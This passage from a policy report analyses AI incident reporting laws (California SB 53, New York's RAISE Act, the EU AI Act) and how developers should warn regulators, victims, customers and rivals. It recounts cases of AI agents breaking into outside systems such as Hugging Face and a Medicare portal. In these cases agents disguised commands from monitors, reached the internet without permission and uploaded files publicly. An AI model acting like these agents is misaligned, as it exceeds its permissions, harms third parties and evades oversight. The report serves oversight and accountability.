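But courts can make a developer pay only for harm that somebody traces back to the developer, and some victims of Anthropic's break-ins had not noticed them. If victims can prove only one case in ten, the developer will expect to pay for a tenth of the harm, unless courts award extra damages to make up the difference. Liability also works badly for the worst catastrophes, because no company can pay for more harm than it is worth.

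A regulator that could stop a system would deal with the competition problem more directly. Jackson praises the decision on GPT-6.1 but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Amodei at least partly agrees, and wants regulators to be able to block releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under clear procedures. If a regulator suspended both products in the example, each developer would lose 1 instead of 2, and neither would lose customers to the other.

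To get that result, the regulator has to treat competitors alike. The US government's June order against Fable 5 did not, so rivals could take Anthropic's customers and attackers could switch to other models. A regulator that learns of a weakness in one company's product should test competing products for it before deciding which to suspend. If the danger is too urgent to wait, it should test them immediately after the decision.

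## What must be reported to governments, and how fast?

A regulator must know about a problem before it can suspend a dangerous product or test competing products for the same weakness. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some incidents, within deadlines ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. Most of these duties depend on harm, so a developer that finds that a safeguard is much weaker than it believed can often legally keep the discovery to itself.

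### Who must report, and by when

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of an incident but cuts the main reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

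The EU has separate rules for models and for systems. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Future of Life Institute adds that they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

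Articles 20 and 73 of the Act cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements, but it will have little practical effect until they apply.

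| Law | Who must report | Trigger | To whom | Deadline | Maximum fine | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | Same as California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 1, 2027 |
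| EU, Article 55 and the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; for signatories, 2 to 15 days by severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Usually a national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by member states | Effectively not until the high-risk rules apply |
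| EU, Article 20 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | National market surveillance authority | Immediately | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |

The American fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but neither state's law sets a fine for failing to do so. The original RAISE Act would have allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*.

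Wei and Heim (2026) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rules mainly require companies to remove and report unlawful content.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

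- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

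The fourth kind doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping control.

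Only the fourth kind can require a report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied the weights of a company's most capable model, these laws would not require the company to tell either state until the theft had led to an injury or a catastrophe.

The 24-hour duty has the same gap, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer learns that someone plans to use its model's instructions to make a weapon, there may not yet be an incident as the laws define it. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, but these laws do not clearly require it.

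The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* says that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open, which gives companies some leeway. The Commission published a reporting form in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, but companies still have to decide whether an incident is serious.

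The two cases below show how much depends on these definitions.

| Law | A filter is far weaker than claimed, with no known misuse | An agent enters another company's system during a test |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No report | Only if the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | No report, unless the state adds a rule | Same as California |
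| EU, Article 55 and the Code | No incident report, but a signatory must update its safety report | Probably, within 5 days for a signatory |
| EU, Article 73 | No report | Only if a high-risk system caused a serious incident |
| EU, Article 20 | Only if the filter is part of a high-risk system and its weakness creates a risk | Only if the agent is a high-risk system that presents a risk |

### The weak filter

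Suppose a developer has announced that its filter against weapons requests can withstand 100 hours of expert attack. A new tester then finds a universal jailbreak in two hours. The developer searches its logs and finds no sign that anyone else has used the jailbreak.

SB 53 does not require the developer to file an incident report, even though the filter's margin is a fiftieth of what the developer believed. But the law does prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably protects the original claim of 100 hours. That exception would not protect the developer if it repeated the claim after the test.

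If a large developer had promised a filter of that strength in its published safety framework, it might also be violating the framework, and California can fine it for that. The developer could weaken the promise instead, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders might then learn about the problem, but only because the developer had made a specific promise.

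New York nearly covered this case. The original RAISE Act would have required developers to report a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" within 72 hours if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak for weapons requests would probably have qualified. The rewritten act uses California's definition instead, but it lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency, so New York may still be able to require these reports by regulation.

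Among the rules in force, the European Commission's Code comes closest to requiring a report. A signatory sends the AI Office a safety report before release, and must update it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. A filter with a fiftieth of its supposed strength is a clear example. But the deadlines for reporting incidents do not apply to these updates, and a company that has not signed the Code can try to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

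Article 20 will be stricter. Once it applies, a provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk must immediately investigate and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been harmed. The nuclear industry has a similar duty to report unanalysed conditions. Article 20 would cover a hiring tool whose safeguard against discrimination does not work, but usually not a general chatbot whose filter against weapons requests fails, because the chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act.

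### The agent that enters another company's system

When Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a test, nobody was physically injured, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Under California's definition, the break-in would therefore be reportable only if the model had used deception against Anthropic to subvert its controls or monitoring. Nothing Anthropic has published about the Opus 4.7 runs clearly shows that it did.

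The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer, because some of them disguised their commands. However, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Whether the law required a report could depend on which records the agents altered and whether a failed attempt to mislead a monitor counts as subverting it.

The exception for tests, which OpenAI might also invoke, covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. It is harder to determine whether the episode demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", because neither state's law sets a threshold for a material increase.

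These laws therefore treat two similar break-ins differently depending on how the model behaved towards its own developer. That behaviour matters for safety, but it makes no difference to the company whose data the agent took. A better definition would also cover any unauthorised entry into an outside system by an agent acting without human direction.

The EU Code probably covers both break-ins. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's life, including before release. A signatory would have to decide whether the breach was serious and, if so, report it within five days. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, but the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was not. OpenAI could therefore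 argue that the duty covered only GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part.

A company in this position should still report. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. A company that did not report would be relying on a narrow reading of a definition that no court has tested.

### When the clock starts

The drafting of New York's law shows that politicians understood the importance of when the reporting clock starts. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul first proposed a 15-day deadline that applied only once an incident had definitely occurred, as in California. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), shortened the deadline to 72 hours, still counted from a "determination". The final text also starts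 the clock when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a *reasonable belief* that an incident has occurred.

This addition stops a company from postponing its deadline by never reaching a conclusion. The 72 hours begin once its staff have the relevant facts, even if no manager has called the event an incident. California's reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery, so a company can argue that it was still investigating and had not yet discovered one.

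The EU rules combine the two approaches. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a slow investigation into the cause doesn't extend it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. In some cases the time limit starts when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Providers should therefore make sure deployers can reach them quickly.

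OpenAI's experience shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report any escape of its agents from their test or training environment. The deadline would have depended on which event started the clock:

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Deadline at 72 hours | Deadline at 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees forbidden internet access and the agents' message board | About May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
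| Responders learn that agents have taken over the package service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face on July 11. A report due 15 days after the first sighting would have arrived a month before the attack, while one due 72 hours after confirmation would have arrived 12 days after it. Starting the deadline at the sighting instead of the confirmation makes the report due almost eight weeks earlier, whereas shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours makes it due only 12 days earlier.

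If the deadline runs from the first suspicion, however, more reports will be false alarms, and companies may know little when they report. The laws partly allow for this. Developers can amend their reports in California and New York, and Article 73 lets them send an incomplete report first. Wei and Heim suggest this kind of phased reporting for severe incidents, because it lets the government decide whether to respond while the company keeps investigating.

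Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to experiment with repairs should therefore file a short report first.

But all of these deadlines depend on the developer knowing about the incident. Anthropic's earliest known break-in happened in January, and the company found it in August. Even a one-hour deadline would have made no difference during those months. Reporting laws need to be paired with a duty to monitor, or a company that looks less carefully will have less to report. The Code partly does this by requiring signatories to watch outside sources, such as news reports and incident databases, and to give users and third parties a way to report incidents.

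A deadline for investigating would also help, as in the nuclear rule that gives manufacturers 60 days to evaluate a possible defect. A developer can set its own, much shorter limit and report any suspected problem it has not ruled out by then. Someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether to report. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) found nobody named as responsible for incident reporting in frontier developers' public governance documents. The companies may have appointed people privately, but outsiders cannot check.

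### Filings and enforcement so far

The public cannot easily find out whether developers are obeying these laws. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from January 1, 2027, and New York's must do so from 2028. Until the first of this information is published, the public will have no official record of whether OpenAI, Anthropic or anyone else filed a report about the break-ins of 2026.

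Some secrecy is sensible, because a report may describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. But the reports that officials publish could be too general for anyone to learn from. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymised description of an unusual incident may identify the company, so officials may publish little more than a count of incidents.

Enforcement is just as hard to judge. Only California's Attorney General can sue for a fine under SB 53. In the EU, the reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not begin enforcing it until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Anthropic's first disclosures and the attack on Hugging Face both came in the last weeks before enforcement could begin.

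A federal law could still replace the state deadlines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the state law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to promote a single federal framework. Both states can let a developer comply with a federal reporting standard instead of their own if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. In New York, the developer must also send the state a copy of each report. A weaker federal law could override the state rules only if it expressly displaced or conflicted with them.

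The EU's high-risk rules are also still unsettled in practice. Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* infers from the draft's examples that the Commission intends the reporting duty to be broad. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, the draft would limit Article 73 reports to violations of fundamental rights.

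### Mandatory or confidential reporting

A government can require reports and punish companies that fail to make them, or it can encourage people to report by promising not to punish those who do. The Commission's draft guidance is meant both to detect risks early and to ensure accountability. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few pursue both learning and accountability, because people are less willing to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them.

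Mandatory systems are good at collecting reports of serious harm. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database come from medical device manufacturers, which are legally required to submit them. Mandatory reporting may also make companies more careful. When states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent.

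Reporting rules work poorly when companies can dispute what must be reported. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. Car manufacturers also exploited unclear federal rules by denying that faults were safety defects, and one later recalled its cars for the same faults. AI developers could similarly dispute the meaning of terms such as "materially increased catastrophic risk".

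Voluntary systems can collect far more information about events that did no harm. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm, so a hospital that counted only major harm would have missed nearly all of them.

Aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system. Since 1975, people in the industry have sent more than two million confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, removes identifying details, and has no power to regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. Physicians have similar concerns about punishment. In one survey, 72 per cent said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

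The aviation model does not transfer easily, however. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate more. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, whereas in aviation unions help run one of the other reporting programmes.

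According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But it is unclear how they use the agreement in practice, and sharing information with each other does not ensure that any government receives it.

Voluntary reporting to the US government may have become less attractive since the summer of 2026, when officials learned of a bypass in Claude Fable 5 and their response took the model off the market for 18 days. A developer that finds a similar bypass in its own product now has a strong commercial reason not to report it voluntarily.

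AI therefore needs both kinds of reporting. Governments should require a developer to report a serious shortfall even when there is no known harm, because companies have too much to lose by reporting it voluntarily. To limit trivial reports, the duty could apply only to failures of safeguards that the developer was relying on to prevent catastrophic harm. The first report could be a page long and leave out the method of attack, so that a leak would not help anyone repeat the attack.

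A reporting requirement could punish honest companies for testing their safeguards, since a company that never tests its filter will never have to report that the filter is weak. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring regular tests and by fining companies for hiding a shortfall rather than for finding one.

For near misses and smaller problems, a confidential channel open to individual employees would be more useful. California already protects some employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. But the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in May may not have thought it was seeing a danger of that kind or a violation. The team needed somewhere to report an odd observation without accusing anyone. CAISI, which tests models for the US government but does not regulate them, could run such a channel if Congress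 limited how other agencies could use the reports.

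## Who else should be told, and when?

A report to a regulator may not reach the people who can do most to limit the damage. An organisation that an agent has broken into can fix the vulnerability, customers can stop relying on a safeguard that has failed, and other developers can look for the same fault in their own models. The public can press for better rules or stop using the product. A developer has to decide how much to tell each group and how soon, usually before it understands what went wrong.

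OpenAI handled notification badly in Australia in 2026. One of its agents broke into a government website in June, but the government didn't get its first warning until September, in an email to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then tried a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it got the portal's server to run its instructions and copied both public and non-public files. According to the government, the portal held only aggregate figures and the agent accessed no personal information.

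Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on November 23. The last two dates in the table come from Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). All the dates are in Australian time. It was still June 18 in the United States when the agent got in.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
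|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
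| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

### Why the warning took so long

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The two delays need different remedies. OpenAI found the breach only because the attack on Hugging Face led it to search the records of billions of agent runs, so only better monitoring could have shortened the first delay.

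OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to share even partial information. OpenAI had apologised publicly the week before.

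A two-line message on August 12 would have been enough for Services Australia to take the portal offline and save its logs. It did not need the further details OpenAI gathered, though some were useful. They let OpenAI explain in its email how the agent had got in, and report no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept its access.

Until the agency acted, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claims that attackers now first use a software flaw about 10 hours after it is discovered, down from about two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is even roughly right, 29 days was far too long.

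OpenAI also chose a poor channel. It emailed an inbox meant for members of the public who had spotted a security problem, and described its news as a "security vulnerability". This fits OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), under which the company generally follows the recipient's own procedure for reporting flaws. That rule suits a researcher who has noticed a flaw in someone else's software, but OpenAI's agent had used the flaw to break in, so OpenAI should have phoned the recipient's head of security. The policy also let OpenAI contact national cyber security bodies, and the company had access to the government, since Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister about a week before the email.

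The Australian government was slow too. Its staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. The government had not detected the break-in on its own, and Kwon agreed that it might never have done so without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese asked investigators to find out why it had not. The tabled messages also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But even if staff had passed the news on instantly, the government would still have learned of the breach 83 days late.

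### What an affected organisation needs

An organisation that gets an early warning can fix the vulnerability, replace stolen passwords and check whether anyone else has exploited it. Telling the organisation early carries little risk of a leak, because it has a strong reason to keep quiet about a vulnerability it hasn't yet fixed. The main drawback is that some warnings will be false alarms.

Suppose a developer sends warnings after two days instead of 29, and one in five is mistaken. To warn 100 organisations with a real problem, it has to send 125 notices. If a security team spends two days on each mistaken notice, the 25 mistaken notices waste 50 days of work. The 100 correct notices give their recipients a total of 2,700 extra days to fix the problem. The false-alarm rate is invented, but it would have to be very high before waiting made sense.

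In July, Anthropic was quicker than OpenAI to notify affected organisations, starting within three days of identifying its break-ins. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic says it has found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, so it has not yet had to do this. It was no better than OpenAI at detection, since it did not find its January break-in until August.

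OpenAI has also given notice quickly. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Kwon said new real-time monitoring later helped it tell the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another agent's unauthorised access, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). The number of cases may explain part of the Medicare delay. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, while Anthropic had only a handful to contact. But a company with that many organisations to warn should assign more staff to the task.

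OpenAI's rule on when to notify affected organisations is still vague. On October 15, nine days after Kwon endorsed giving partial information, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company contacts an organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. He gave no deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, and pointed out that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to hear immediately. Confidence that an agent got into an organisation's systems should be enough. If OpenAI also waits until it is confident about everything the agent did, its next warning could be as late as the one to Services Australia.

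A first warning needs only a few facts: which system the agent entered, when, how it got in (if known), and what the developer doesn't yet know. It should also include the phone number of someone who can answer questions. The developer should then keep calling until someone with the authority to act confirms receiving the warning.

### Customers

The Medicare agent was internal, so OpenAI had no customers to warn about it. When the fault is in a product that customers use, a warning lets them switch off a feature, have staff approve risky actions, move to a fallback or check past work for damage.

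OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that reviews what an agent is doing and can stop the conversation. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. This is good advice, but customers can't learn from a permanent warning that the monitor has turned out to be much worse than OpenAI had believed.

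A customer may have planned around a particular level of protection. Say a shop lets an agent issue 1,000 refunds a day, of which 10 are wrong, and expects a monitor to catch nine of those 10. If the monitor catches only half, five wrong refunds get through each day instead of one. If the shop knows this, it can have an employee approve the largest refunds until the developer repairs the monitor. Otherwise it will keep losing money and may blame its own staff.

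A notice to thousands of customers is effectively public, and some of those customers may be attackers. The developer should therefore name the affected versions and explain what to do, without describing how to get past the safeguard. If even that would reveal too much, it can restrict the feature at the same moment it tells customers. Some customers may leave when they find out, but a developer that keeps quiet for that reason exposes them to a risk they have not agreed to.

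### Other developers

Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had announced the attack on Hugging Face. This is strong evidence that developers should warn each other, and it suggests they should do so before anyone gets hurt. Around May 26, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. If OpenAI had told its rivals then, Anthropic might have started its review eight weeks earlier.

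A company has reasons to hesitate before telling its rivals, who can leak the news or use it to win customers. A full explanation may also reveal how the company trains its models. Still, competitors have exchanged unflattering findings before. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour and published the results in parallel. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who report Anthropic's side, found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the two companies had time to agree on that exercise, and a warning about a live fault has to go out much faster.

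Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a standing arrangement for sharing such information. Its main idea is to send different information to different recipients:

- Details of how a company builds and uses its models, including training runs that are still to come, go only to governments.
- Evidence about risks and harms, including near misses, goes to governments, to other developers and to independent experts.
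- Descriptions of safeguards, and of the occasions when they failed, go to the same three groups.

Only developers that contribute information would receive any. Kolt and colleagues want this rule to encourage companies to join and to stop others from benefiting without contributing. They concede that safeguards are hard to separate from commercially valuable techniques, because a new method of aligning a model is both.

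The division by recipient makes sense, because a rival can check its own agents for an escape route without learning how OpenAI trained the agent that found it. Developers should share the fuller analysis only with those that share their own, but they should send urgent warnings to every developer that might have the same fault, including those that have not joined. If a non-member's agents break into a hospital, the hospital suffers for the developer's decision not to join.

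The proposal also depends on capable governments. Kolt and colleagues want the officials who receive reports to be able to protect, understand and act on sensitive information. They suggest sending different kinds of information to different specialist agencies. Governments need to improve too, since in Australia the warning took nine days to get from one agency to the national cyber security officials.

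### OpenAI's rules for telling the public

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers, and people at OpenAI knew but chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers first made the episode public in early September, after finding about 17,000 posts and rebuilding deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

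OpenAI had sorted its cases into security incidents, which followed an established procedure, and research findings, which it could publish when it liked. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real but disputes OpenAI's claim that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, on the grounds that the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

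On September 16, OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of misaligned behaviour. Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

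| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, may involve notifying third parties or a broader safety review | None |

According to Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said it would have put the attack on Hugging Face on the slowest track. The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too. The extra time makes sense because an affected organisation may need to close a security hole before the public hears about it. It may also need time to decide whether to be named, a choice OpenAI gives organisations in cases from its review of old records.

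The drawback is that OpenAI can take longest to disclose cases in which an agent has harmed an outsider. It has committed to disclosing them eventually, but without a date nobody can hold it to that. It could set one deadline for privately warning the affected organisation and a later one for publishing. OpenAI took about 20 business days to send a private email about the Medicare breach, longer than its current deadline for publishing a case that needs a minor investigation.

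### Should developers publish near misses?

Several of the six reports describe behaviour that might have done harm in other circumstances. In one case from April 2026, a group of agents had to complete a workbook using only local files. They struggled to share the files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If the files had contained medical records, this would have been a serious leak. Other developers who read the report can test how their own agents behave when they have no approved way to share files.

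Publication also lets outsiders check a company's account. Researchers reconstructed the wiki posts without OpenAI's help, and the company acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a registry of software packages, only after other people had reported it. Outsiders cannot check the account of a near miss that leaves no public trace, so they depend on the company or on evaluators who work inside it.

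OpenAI signed agreements with four such evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, can publish its conclusions and explain how any redactions affect them. OpenAI can ask it to leave out confidential information, but can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

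One objection to publishing near misses is that people may copy them. This is a serious concern with jailbreaks, but much less so when an agent misbehaved on its own, since a criminal learns little from hearing that an agent uploaded some files. Unpatched weaknesses are a stronger reason to wait. If attackers really need only 10 hours, publishing the details of the Medicare flaw before Services Australia had fixed it would have been reckless. But a company can leave out the technical details and publish the rest.

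Legal exposure probably worries companies more. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October, while the company was disclosing further incidents. Albanese said in September that investigators would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges over the Medicare breach. A lawyer could reasonably advise a company in this position not to disclose anything voluntarily.

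Australia is trying to change that calculation. In November its government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including that companies must report within a time limit. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, and the government is considering a new offence for those that fail to prevent serious harm. The protection would have to be generous, because a company that keeps quiet about a near miss will often get away with it.

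Disclosing near misses can also hurt a company's reputation. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual cases and do not show how often models misbehave, but a company that publishes six cases will still look worse than one that publishes none. It may also be accused of hype. When OpenAI disclosed that it had taken a misaligned internal model offline until it could build better safeguards, it kept the news off its official account for fear of appearing to hype its technology, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. Requiring every developer to report the same kinds of near miss would remove much of the disadvantage honest companies face. OpenAI says it wants to develop common criteria with other companies and regulators.

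### A short notice, then corrections

Most of these objections apply to publishing too much detail, not to publishing early. A developer can publish a few sentences within days, leave out anything that would help an attacker, and add dated corrections as it learns more. OpenAI did roughly this with Hugging Face, announcing its role within a day of making the connection and publishing a fuller account five weeks later.

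Under the September framework, OpenAI intends to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes the company as admitting that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report. OpenAI said the first six cases came from the previous six months, but the earliest dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication.

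First accounts will contain mistakes. The Associated Press had to correct the date of the Medicare breach in its story, and Australian ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed their officials 12 days after the email. Small errors do little damage if the developer corrects them openly.

Wrong explanations are worse, because people remember them. Anthropic took six weeks to withdraw its claim about what Mythos 5 had believed, and by then many readers had probably stopped following the story. A first notice should therefore report only what the developer has observed, such as which system the agent entered and when, and leave the reasons for later. The developer should keep the original text visible beside each correction so readers can see what changed.

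The notice should also give the date of the next update, since a company could otherwise publish two vague sentences and say nothing more. For cases that involve third parties, OpenAI could promise a public notice within 30 days of warning the affected organisation, leaving out the organisation's name and technical details if the flaw is still unfixed. Its policy on software flaws already allows it to go public when a vendor does not respond or fails to act. The 30 days are a guess, and some repairs will take longer, but a company that needs more time can say so publicly and explain why.

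## How should assumptions be revised before a restart?

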